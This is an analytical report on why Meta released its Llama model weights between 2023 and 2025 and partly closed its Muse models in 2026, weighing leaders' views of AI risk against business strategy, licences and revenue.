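# Why Meta Released Its AI Model Weights: Leaders' Views of Risk or Business Strategy

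## Meta's model releases since 2023 and two explanations for them

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text. From 2023 to 2025 it let outsiders download most of these models for free under the name Llama, while OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on their own computers and charged for access. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a major language model that nobody outside the company could download. Since August 2026 it has given some models away and sold access to others.

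Observers give two explanations for Meta's years of openness. Some say that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, for many years its chief AI scientist, doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe and so saw little reason to withhold models. Others say that Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, stood to gain if the AI models its rivals sell became cheap.

### What a developer hands over with the weights

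A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and guesses the next word or piece of a word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training on trillions of pieces of text adjusts them until the guesses become good. Nearly everything the model can do is then stored in the weights. The program that runs them can be short, and one reader of LWN, a Linux news site, put it at about a thousand lines of code in a comment on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024).

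In practice, a model is a large file. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights and would normally need over 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta got this below 20 gigabytes by storing each weight in roughly four bits, so the model runs on a home computer with a single graphics card, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are used to compute any one piece of text. It fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

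With a closed model, the developer keeps the model file. Customers use the developer's app or, usually for a fee, its API, which sends their text to the developer's computers and returns the answer. The developer can watch what people ask, turn customers away, quickly add a filter, raise the price or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone who accepts the licence can download the file and run it. This can cost a business less and leave it in control of its data, though CNA's report on Muse Spark Open noted that running such a model at scale takes considerable computing power and expertise. Businesses that lack these can rent the model from a hosting company. Together AI, Groq and several others offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the day Meta released it.

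Open source is an older and stricter idea from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the code. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, an AFP report of July 2024, gives the Linux operating system and the Apache web server as examples. Weights are a poor match for source code. Another LWN reader compared them to the finished program that a computer executes, and the training data to the source from which programmers build it. Somebody with only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot see what it learned from or rebuild it from scratch. Meta has not published the training data of Llama 2 or its successors, and it attached conditions to their use. LWN therefore thought it "debatable at best" whether Llama was open source, as Meta describes it, but granted that it was more open than many alternatives.

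Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer cannot delete or correct the copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also change the model, including the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

### The releases

*Meta's main language models, February 2023 to November 2026*

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Researchers, on application; leaked a week later |
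| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone accepting the licence, most businesses included |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Anyone accepting the licence |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone accepting the licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Anyone accepting the licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nobody outside Meta at launch |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, under a standard open source licence |
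| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Nobody outside Meta |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone accepting the licence |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Nobody outside Meta at launch |

When Meta launched Llama 4, it released the weights of two models and previewed a third, larger one, Behemoth, whose weights it never released. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* reported that Meta described Behemoth as its most powerful model yet and as a teacher for the others.

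Muse Spark was a clear break from Meta's practice of releasing open weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. That is true of the company's main language models but not of all its AI work, because in June 2023 Meta described a speech generator, Voicebox, and withheld it, citing the risk of misuse. People could use Muse Spark in Meta's own products, and a few selected partners got a private preview of an API. On the day of the launch, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

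The first of them, Muse Glimmer, came four months later. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, and published it under Apache 2.0, a licence that software developers have used for decades (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The same day, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "soon" release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its latest foundation model. Muse Spark Open, evidently the release he meant, appeared on 15 October, but by then it was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, Meta had released the Muse Wonder series, which it called its most capable to date and offered through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026).

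Muse Ember does not fit a simple pattern in which Meta now closes its strongest models and opens the lesser ones. Meta presented it in November as the smallest and most efficient Muse model, for routine work such as sorting documents and carrying out parts of coding jobs. At launch, Meta sold access through its API at 10 cents per million input tokens (pieces of text) and 50 cents per million output tokens. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) contains no offer of weights, though Meta may still release them, as it later did for Muse Spark.

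Meta's scientific work, meanwhile, has continued much as before. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes a summit on open source AI for science that the company's research laboratory, FAIR, held in October 2026. At the summit, FAIR released a faster version of its model for simulating atoms and shared an open library of more than 45,000 computer-checked mathematical definitions and results. These projects have little to do with chatbots, and Meta does not sell them.

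### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced the original LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a research release in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta's researchers reported that the version with 13 billion beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most tests. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta said it set these limits partly to prevent misuse.

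The limits held for a week. On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the weights. BitTorrent users copy files from one another instead of from a central site. Another user then proposed on the public page for Meta's LLaMA code that Meta add the link to its own instructions to save bandwidth. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but kept approving researchers as before. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process and that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

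Outsiders quickly built on the model. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later a group at Stanford University reported that it had spent less than $600 turning the smallest version into an assistant that follows instructions. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to complain that Meta had released the model with too little protection against its spread and abuse. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2 with no application procedure and allowed most companies to build products on it.

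The record before the leak only partly supports reading this sequence as an accident that Meta later presented as a plan. Meta was already in the habit of sharing research before March 2023. FAIR had published its research and code since its founding in 2013, and Meta had given away PyTorch, the software that much of the field uses to build its models. In May 2022 Meta also released a family of language models called OPT. Anyone could download the smaller ones, but researchers had to apply for the largest, which had 175 billion weights, and could not use it commercially. LLaMA followed much the same pattern. However, Meta had not publicly shown any plan to give businesses a leading language model for free.

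Meta says Llama 2 was in training from January 2023, so the leak cannot have prompted Meta to build it. The leak may well have changed the terms of the model's release, though. Once LLaMA was circulating, Meta could see how much outside developers would do with a free model and that no disaster had followed. Both observations made a wider release easier to defend, but developer demand bears on the business explanation and the absence of harm on the one based on leaders' views of risk. A company that feared its own model would probably have responded to the leak with tighter controls, whereas Meta loosened them.

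### Who could decide

A belief can only explain Meta's releases if someone with power over them held it. Zuckerberg had that power throughout. He owns well under a fifth of the stock, but his shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. He also put his own name to the main changes in Meta's approach: the July 2024 letter praising open source AI, the April 2026 promise of open Muse models, and the August 2026 announcement.

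LeCun had less power than Zuckerberg. He set up FAIR in 2013, became chief AI scientist in 2018 and kept that title until he left around the end of 2025. He had a prominent public voice and much influence over research, but no authority over Meta's products. His doubts about catastrophic risk therefore contributed to the releases only to the extent that they influenced Zuckerberg or shaped practices at FAIR that Zuckerberg chose to keep.

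According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Alexandr Wang has been Meta's chief AI officer since June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, the data firm he co-founded. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the Muse models. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he defended his and Zuckerberg's safety decisions, including delaying the launch of Muse by several months. Wang was answering critics, so his reasons for the delay call for some caution. His account is more useful as evidence of who makes these decisions, because he named himself and Zuckerberg.

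### Two explanations and a mixture

According to the belief explanation, Meta released weights because its leaders thought the danger was small. Any laboratory has ordinary reasons to share a model, such as a good reputation among researchers and free improvements from outsiders. Other companies hold back because they fear what people might do with the model, and a company without that fear would naturally share. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg went further and argued that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". A leader who believed this might publish weights even if he worried a good deal about AI, because he would expect openness to reduce the danger.

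The commercial explanation is that Meta released weights because doing so served its business. Skeptics quoted by The Star thought that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. Zuckerberg also gave a business reason in the same letter in which he argued for safety. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's technology again.

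These explanations can both be true. If they are, Meta probably released the weights for business reasons, and its leaders' low fear of AI only removed an objection to doing so. In that case, Meta could close its models if its leaders came to fear AI more or if releasing the weights stopped benefiting the business.

If leaders' views of risk determined the releases, Meta should publish models that it has tested and found harmless, even when it could sell them, and withhold alarming ones, even when publishing them would hurt a rival. Changes in the market should make no difference unless the leaders' view of the risk changes too. If business strategy determined the releases, they should depend on Meta's competitive position and revenue. A company with few paying customers loses little by giving a model away and may hurt its rivals badly. Once it has a model good enough to sell, giving that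 model away means losing substantial revenue.

Meta may have closed its models in 2026 for commercial reasons or out of caution. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch of Muse Spark that the model was competitive with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across many tasks, by Meta's own tests, whereas reviewers had panned Llama 4. The timing suggests a commercial motive, because Meta closed its models when it again had something to sell. But a more capable model is usually also more dangerous, so a cautious company might have done the same.

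The commercial explanation also has a weakness, because it can be used to explain opposite choices. The doubters of 2024 said that Meta opened its models because it was behind, but The Indian Express wrote in 2026 that Meta turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Being behind cannot explain both choices without another factor, such as a new plan to earn money from the models directly. Meta also doesn't need open weights to put pressure on rivals, since a cheap closed model can have much of the same effect as a free open one. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Zuckerberg complained of other laboratories' "very high margins" when Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models. It added that advertising revenue lets Meta subsidise its AI.

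The mixed case is even harder to distinguish from the purely commercial one, because Meta would release the same models in both as long as its leaders are not afraid. The two cases differ only for a model that Meta considers dangerous but would still profit from publishing. Meta would release that model if its motives were purely commercial, but withhold it if release also required low fear. A small model with little capacity for harm tests the belief explanation instead, because Meta has a reason to withhold it for revenue but not out of caution.

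## How giving models away can serve Meta's business

In his July 2024 letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that open models were good for developers, Meta and the world. The part about Meta is his fullest written account of the business reasons. In it, he makes four arguments and cites Meta's record with earlier open projects.

Not all of these are arguments for publishing weights. Some are reasons for Meta to have its own model, which it could do without releasing the weights. Others show only that Meta would lose little by publishing them, but it would still need a reason to do so.

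### The reasons in the July 2024 letter

Zuckerberg began by accusing Apple of taxing developers, applying arbitrary rules and limiting what Meta could build. One of those rules, introduced in 2021, made apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta's finance chief at the time, David Wehner, estimated that the change would cut the company's 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Analysts were still asking about the damage in April 2023, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

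Meta avoids most of the equivalent danger in AI by training its own model. If it rented the model behind its assistant from OpenAI, OpenAI could raise the price or forbid certain uses. Nobody can do that to Meta with Llama, whether or not Meta releases the weights. An open-weight model from another company would protect Meta almost as well.

A broader version of the worry does involve openness. Apple's power comes from the people who carry iPhones, and Meta would still have to reach them through those phones even if it wrote an excellent operating system of its own. Similarly, people might one day find shops, news and friends through a single company's AI assistant, and a private model would not help Meta much then. Free weights make a single gatekeeper less likely because they make it easier for many companies to build assistants. However, they do not give any of those companies ChatGPT's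 users, and Apple's large and loyal user base made it hard to escape.

The second argument depends on openness more than any of the others. Zuckerberg wrote that Llama needed an ecosystem of tools, efficiency improvements and chips tuned to run it. If Meta were the only user, he thought, no such ecosystem would develop and Llama would lose out, as the closed versions of Unix did when the free Linux took much of their market. Chipmakers and programmers work on the models their customers run, so if many customers run Llama, the resulting software fits Llama and Meta can use it to run its own assistant more cheaply. Outsiders cannot do this work on a model they can reach only through an API.

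Small savings matter at Meta's scale. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg said that by the end of 2024 the company would have computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Software that cut that whole fleet's computing needs by 5 percent would free the equivalent of 30,000 chips. Language models used only part of the fleet, so the real saving would be smaller but could still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

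Meta could have gained much of this benefit by releasing only the two smaller Llama 3.1 models and keeping its best and largest one private. All three have the same basic design, so software that speeds up the smallest usually helps with the largest too.

Zuckerberg's third argument was that Meta gives up little by releasing its models. He expected competition in AI to stay so close that publishing any one model would not surrender a large lead over the next best. This argument holds only while Meta has no large lead. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama hurts Meta's rivals. If other companies would soon publish something just as good, prices will fall anyway, and Meta's release makes little difference.

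Finally, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", so publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a closed provider. Again, this only shows that releasing Llama costs Meta little. Companies keep many things private even though they don't sell them. For example, Meta does not sell the software that chooses what people see on Facebook, and Zuckerberg told analysts in 2023 that Meta had not opened the code for its core products.

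*Zuckerberg's four business arguments and what each requires*

| Argument | Would a closed model of Meta's own be enough? |
|---|---|
| Avoid dependence on a competitor | Mostly, unless one company comes to control how people reach AI |
| Gain tools and chips that suit Llama | No, but smaller open models might bring much of the benefit |
| Rivals will catch up anyway | Yes; this lowers the cost of release and is no reason for it |
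| Meta does not sell access | Yes, for the same reason |

In the letter, Zuckerberg is frank about Meta's self-interest but less so about its rivals. He told developers that they could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. He also wrote that open release undercuts the revenue of companies that sell access, and accused several of them of lobbying governments against open source. But he did not list weaker competitors among Meta's gains, which skeptics quoted by The Star that week said was his motive.

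Mark Zuckerberg did not write that he hoped to damage competitors, but that proves little about whether he had this motive. He would have left it out if he didn't have it, and he would also have avoided putting it in writing if he did, because the US Federal Trade Commission was suing Meta for illegally maintaining a monopoly.

### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg had given investors much the same business case more than a year before the letter. On the April 2023 earnings call, about eight weeks after LLaMA leaked and three months before Meta released Llama 2, he said that most companies training large language models had business models that led them to a closed approach. He saw a chance for Meta to help create an open ecosystem instead. He said much of the industry would then standardize on the open tools and improve them, and other companies would find it easier to connect their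 products to Meta's.

Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked Zuckerberg to say more. Zuckerberg answered that Meta did not sell cloud computing, the rental of computers and software over the internet, and so had no reason to keep its infrastructure private. He said Meta was "playing a different game" from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which do sell cloud computing, and so had different incentives. He expected these incentives to lead Meta to open more of its "lower level models and tools" while keeping its products closed.

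He was also asked whether Meta would sell access to its AI through an API, as OpenAI did. The Stack quoted him as saying he saw the models more as "a kind of back-end infrastructure advantage", with possible links to Meta's products. So Meta already had a commercial case for open models, and had turned away from selling API access, before it first gave businesses a free licence to Llama with Llama 2.

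Zuckerberg returned to the subject in February 2024, saying that some people wondered how Meta benefited from giving away the results of so much research and computing power. He said first that outside scrutiny makes open software safer and cheaper to run. He also said that an industry standard makes it easier to bring new inventions into Meta's products, and that openness helps Meta recruit because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. He argued that Meta would lose little, since turning a model into a product takes a lot of further work and Meta has data that others lack. He added that other open source models would be available anyway.

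Recruitment is a reasonable argument for openness because researchers build their careers on work that other people can see and use. A company that hides its models cannot offer them that. But Meta could satisfy many of them by publishing papers and releasing smaller models, as FAIR had done for years.

The same week's earnings calls illustrate how Meta's incentives differed from Google's and Amazon's. VentureBeat's *Inside Meta's AI strategy* noted that Google talked about generative AI in its search and cloud businesses, and Amazon about chips and Bedrock, its service for renting models. Meta earned about 98 percent of its 2023 revenue from advertising. Meta (2024) reported total revenue of $134.9 billion for the year, and the company's finance chief, Susan Li, put advertising revenue at $131.9 billion.

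Executives' statements to investors are good evidence that a business case existed, but weaker evidence that it was the deciding reason. Shareholders expect a return, so even a chief executive who released models out of conviction would have to explain to them how this would benefit the business.

### The precedents of Open Compute and PyTorch

Zuckerberg relied heavily on two earlier projects as examples. One was the Open Compute Project, through which Facebook began publishing its server and data center designs in 2011. Other large buyers adopted the designs, manufacturers produced the same parts in greater numbers, and Facebook paid less for its equipment. In 2014 Zuckerberg said the company had saved $1.2 billion over three years, and in the 2024 letter he said the savings were in the billions.

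Meta benefits in a different way from PyTorch, the software library that FAIR released in early 2017. Programmers outside Meta fix bugs and add features, and Meta can put their work straight into the version it uses. Chipmakers make sure PyTorch runs well on their products. New employees often know how to use it before they join.

Llama is only partly like either of them. Meta can include an outsider's improvement to PyTorch in the next version, but an outsider who improves a copy of Llama produces a different set of weights, and Meta cannot simply merge thousands of such copies into a better model. Meta largely trained each new generation afresh, so it could reuse outsiders' methods and tools but not most of their altered weights. Zuckerberg's claim in 2024 that "open sourcing improves our models" is therefore more convincing for the software around the models than for the models themselves.

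The comparison with Open Compute has a different weakness. Manufacturers can usually make servers more cheaply when they make more of them, but wider use of Llama also increases demand for the scarce chips Meta needs for its own work, which could raise their price. Nobody has published an estimate of what Llama saved Meta that is comparable to the Open Compute figure.

### Revenue from companies that host Llama

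Although Zuckerberg wrote that selling access was not Meta's business model, Meta did earn money from other companies' sales. A court filing unredacted on 19 March 2025 revealed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with companies that host its models (The Daily Star, *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*). The filing was part of *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors accused Meta of infringing their copyright by training Llama on pirated books. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" (*Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals*, 2025).

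When these agreements were reported, a Meta spokesperson pointed to an earnings call at which Zuckerberg had mentioned Meta's intention to share revenue with major hosts, according to All Global News' *Meta's Revenue Sharing with Llama AI Model Hosts Revealed*. In July 2023, just after the release of Llama 2, he had told investors that if companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, Meta should get a portion of the revenue. He did not expect the sums to be large in the near term. Such deals were possible because Meta's licence did not give the very largest companies the free use it gave everyone else.

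The sentence in the letter is still defensible if "business model" means the main way a company makes money, because Meta's share of hosting revenue is tiny compared with its $132 billion from advertising. But that share gave Meta a direct financial interest in Llama's popularity, beyond any savings from better tools, and the letter did not mention it.

How much the hosts paid remains unknown. In the *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Meta hide the names of companies it was partnering or negotiating with. He refused to let it hide its spending on generative AI or its estimates of the revenue.

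In the same court's 25 June ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Chhabria wrote that Meta expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. The upper figure averages $140 billion a year, slightly more than Meta's total revenue in 2023.

The estimate covers all of Meta's generative AI, which could include advertising, paid messages from businesses and subscriptions to its assistant, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of Llama's own earnings. The authors also had a reason to draw attention to it, since commercial use can count against a company that claims a right to copy without permission. But it shows that Meta had large commercial plans for generative AI while its models were still free to download. A company with such plans might well come to see access to its models as another product it could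 sell.

### Making a complement cheap

The idea that Meta gives models away to make rivals' products cheap comes from an older theory about software. Joel Spolsky (2002), a former Microsoft employee who ran a small software firm, set out in *Strategy Letter V* to explain why large, profit-seeking companies were paying programmers to write open source code. He started from the distinction in basic economics between substitutes, which people buy instead of a product (chicken when beef is expensive), and complements, which they buy along with it (petrol for a car).

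When a complement becomes cheaper, demand for the main product rises. For example, cheaper flights to Miami help fill hotel rooms there, so a Miami hotel owner wants fares to be as low as possible. Fares fall to the lowest level airlines can sustain, which economists call the commodity price, when many airlines offer the same flight. Spolsky advised companies to "commoditize their products' complements", which means encouraging so much competition in the complement's market that no seller there can charge much.

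His main example was the personal computer. IBM used standard parts and published the technical details so that other firms could make memory cards and printers for its machines. Cheap accessories helped IBM sell computers. Microsoft then used the same strategy against IBM. It kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers, who copied IBM's design and competed until they earned very little from computers. Microsoft sold the operating system that these cheap computers still needed.

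In *Laws of Tech*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern broadens this idea. Gwern describes a product as a stack of layers the customer needs, such as chips, an operating system and apps. Each company wants to dominate its own layer and have so many competitors in the others that no other company can control them. Gwern argues that a company may therefore release many free products in a layer purely to guard against a future monopolist. Gwern cites LLaMA and PyTorch as examples, and observes that companies that sell advertising or hardware tend to release models, while those that sell the use of models tend not to.

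Meta had done something similar with maps in 2020, when it bought Mapillary, a collection of street-level photographs, and made the data free for commercial use. Gwern counts this among the efforts many companies have made to reduce their dependence on Google Maps.

Language models can complement Meta's advertising. On the April 2023 call, Zuckerberg said that AI could help advertisers make pictures for their ads and could make Meta's apps more engaging, which creates more opportunities to show ads. He also expected tens of millions of small businesses to use AI agents, programs that act on their behalf, to answer customers on Meta's messaging services. These businesses could not afford to pay people to do this. Ads that open a conversation with a business were already bringing in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year. If AI became cheaper, more businesses could hold these conversations,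 and more would buy the ads.

Most of this needs only cheap AI inside Meta's apps, which Meta can provide with a closed model. Releasing the weights helps further when people do the work outside those apps, for example when a creator makes a video with another company's tool and posts it on Instagram.

Unlike hotels and flights, AI assistants and Meta's apps are partly substitutes as well as complements, because they compete for people's time. Free weights help other companies build rival assistants, chat companions and social apps. Meta gains from cheap models only if it earns more from additional content and advertising than it loses to these competitors.

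Gwern's insurance argument helps connect this theory to Zuckerberg's letter. A company that can charge high prices for something essential can usually also dictate how others use it. Zuckerberg wrote that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed ecosystem, which is the danger that commoditizing a layer is meant to remove. Weakening rivals and avoiding lock-in are therefore largely the same policy, and Zuckerberg mentioned the more defensive aim, avoiding lock-in.

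Still, a policy can fit a theory by accident. Spolsky conceded this about Netscape, whose decision to open its web browser's code suited its interest in selling server software. He thought it more likely that its managers did not understand the technology and went along with their programmers. Meta's releases may also have suited its business while coming partly from the habits of FAIR's researchers. But the fit is unlikely to be a pure accident, because by the April 2023 call Zuckerberg had worked out most of the commercial argument himself.

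### When release pays

The considerations so far fit into one comparison. From a purely commercial point of view, releasing a model pays when

ecosystem savings + gain from weaker rivals > lost API revenue + what competitors learn.

The first term covers better tools, cheaper computing and easier recruitment. The second covers whatever Meta gains when competitors have to cut prices or lose customers. Lost API revenue is the money Meta could have earned by selling access, minus any share it gets from hosting companies. The last term is what Meta loses when competitors study the model or build on it.

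The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the answer can change.

*An invented example, in millions of dollars a year*

| Decision | Ecosystem savings | Gain from weaker rivals | Lost API revenue | What competitors learn | Net result of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the best model while selling no access | 400 | 300 | 0 | 200 | +500 |
| Release the best model instead of selling access to it | 400 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | −1,000 |
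| Release the second-best model while selling access to the best | 300 | 200 | 200 | 50 | +250 |

In the first case, Meta has no API business, so it gives up no sales. Release brings benefits of 700 and costs 200, so Meta ends up 500 better off. Zuckerberg described this situation in 2024.

In the second case, Meta could earn 1,500 by selling access, income it would lose if customers could download the model or rent it more cheaply from another company. Release still brings the same savings and puts the same pressure on rivals, but it now leaves Meta 1,000 worse off. Meta could therefore decide to close the model even if nobody there had changed their mind about the dangers of AI.

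In the third case, Meta sells its best model and gives away its second-best. The benefits shrink somewhat, because developers care less about a weaker model and it puts less pressure on rivals. But the costs shrink much more, because customers who need the best model keep paying for it and competitors learn little that they didn't already know. Meta ends up 250 better off than if it kept both models closed.

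This works only if few paying customers are content with the free model. In the example, Meta gains 500 from savings and weaker rivals and loses 50 because competitors learn from the release, which leaves 450 to cover lost sales. Its API would otherwise earn 1,500, so releasing the model loses money if more than 30 percent of that revenue disappears. The free model therefore has to be good enough for developers to adopt, but far enough behind the paid model that customers keep paying. A company can manage this by releasing a model only once it has a better one to sell, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open after Muse Wonder went on sale.

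The same comparison may explain why Meta kept the small Muse Ember closed at launch. Its buyers may care mainly about price and be the first to switch to a free copy, in which case Meta would lose a lot of revenue relative to the benefits. But outsiders cannot observe most of the quantities in this comparison, so they can always choose values after the fact that explain whatever Meta decided.

The comparison also leaves out harm from misuse. A company worried about this would add a term to the right-hand side for lawsuits, damage to its reputation, and harm to other people that its leaders care about apart from its effect on the company. If Meta's leaders set this term at 300 in the third case, they would keep the second-best model closed, because the gain was only 250. If they set it near zero, the decision would depend only on the commercial terms.

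Other companies have opened their products and then tried to close them as the value of selling them changed. Gwern describes how Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, let competitors use its core rules in 2000 to make its game the standard and sell rulebooks. In 2022, after the game had become very popular, the company tried to impose a more restrictive licence, but a revolt by other publishers forced it to retreat. IBM also tried and failed to replace the open design of its personal computer with a patented one. Meta cannot recall Llama, but it could close its models more easily than these companies because each new model is a separate product that it can decline to publish.

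### Prices fell, but rivals' revenue rose

If Meta wanted language models to become cheaper, they did. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, which was better on most tests. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. That price fell by a factor of about 280, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

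How much Llama contributed to the fall in prices is uncertain. OpenAI cut the price of its most popular model by 90 percent on 1 March 2023, when no business had permission to use LLaMA. Chips and software were improving, and Google, Anthropic and others were competing for the same customers. The 7-cent model in the Stanford comparison was a closed model from Google. Free models must have made it harder to charge high prices for models of ordinary ability, but prices would have fallen a lot without them.

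Evidence that Meta gained from weaker rivals is much harder to find. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. Both companies kept growing rapidly in 2026.

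Revenue can rise while prices fall. If the price per token drops to a tenth and customers use forty times as many tokens, revenue quadruples. Customers did use far more, partly because newer models could do more useful work and partly because some of them produce many tokens of intermediate reasoning.

Companies also kept paying high prices for the best models. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model, in March 2024, and the same price for Claude Opus 4 fourteen months later. Only abilities that had been impressive a year or two before became cheap. An open model that trails the leading companies' models commoditizes their old products, but those companies can still charge high prices for new ones.

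OpenAI was also protected because most of its revenue did not come from developers. Friar said in October 2024 that about three quarters of it came from consumers who paid for ChatGPT. Llama was not a direct replacement for ChatGPT. Spolsky had warned that a free alternative does not turn a product into a commodity if switching is a nuisance, and said he kept using his old browser because of a single keyboard shortcut. Developers can often swap one model for another by changing a few lines of code, but a longtime daily ChatGPT user would have to give up habits and saved conversations.

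OpenAI and Anthropic might have grown even faster, or earned higher margins, without Llama. But Zuckerberg evidently did not think open models had reduced competitors' margins enough, because he was still complaining about other labs' margins when Meta set the price of Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown, but Meta may still have released its models in the hope of weakening them. That hope explains the later releases less well than the earlier ones, because by April 2025, when Meta published Llama 4, it could see that two years of free models had not stopped OpenAI's growth. It must have expected some other benefit, such as better tools or a good reputation among developers, or hoped that a stronger open model would succeed where earlier ones had not.

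### Who gained from Llama

Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. The figure shows wide interest but is a poor measure of use, because a single company may download the same file thousands of times as its computers start up, and many people try a model once and delete it.

Surveys of businesses suggest more modest use of open models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in mid-2025 that open models handled 13 percent of the AI work at the companies it surveyed, down from 19 percent six months before. Llama was the most popular open model. Menlo had an interest in the result because it has invested in Anthropic, but the revenue figures also suggest that most large customers preferred to pay for closed models.

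Companies that sell computing were among the clearest winners. Even a free model needs a computer to run it, so cloud computing is a complement of Llama. Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2's launch, even though it was also OpenAI's largest investor. Amazon and Google rented out Llama alongside their own models, and Nvidia sold chips to all of them. Smaller hosts such as Together AI and Groq could offer a capable model without spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train one.

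Developers, researchers and Meta's competitors benefited too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used Llama as the base for some of the smaller reasoning models it released in January 2025.

Giving models away went badly for Stability AI, a British start-up without another source of income. According to Gwern, it paid for the development of free image-generating models and hoped to earn money by hosting and customizing them, but few customers came. Hosting companies, hobbyists and specialized competitors got the gains instead, and Stability's chief executive lost his job after the money ran out. Meta gave away a similar kind of product, but it could afford to because advertising paid for it. Its agreements with hosting companies recovered some of the value that would otherwise have gone to them, but those companies kept the relationship with the customer, which Meta could get only by selling access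 itself.

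## What Meta's licences forbid

Meta could not choose who would gain from Llama, but it could set licence conditions that everyone had to accept, and those conditions are evidence of what it wanted to prevent. A company worried about misuse would restrict dangerous uses and have little reason to single out its rivals, while a company protecting its business would restrict whoever could profit most at its expense. Meta did both, though it could enforce some of the restrictions much more easily than others.

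### The Llama licences

From Llama 2 to Llama 4, Meta let almost everyone except the largest companies use its models commercially for free. If the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million users in the month before a model's release, the company had to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its "sole discretion". The clause in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* repeats the Llama 2 clause from July 2023 almost word for word.

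Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals, and pointed to the AI expertise of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The clause may have locked out ByteDance or Apple, but Microsoft and Google, which are also far above the limit, went on to offer Llama to their cloud customers. It forced those two companies to negotiate with Meta and let Meta ask for a share of the revenue.

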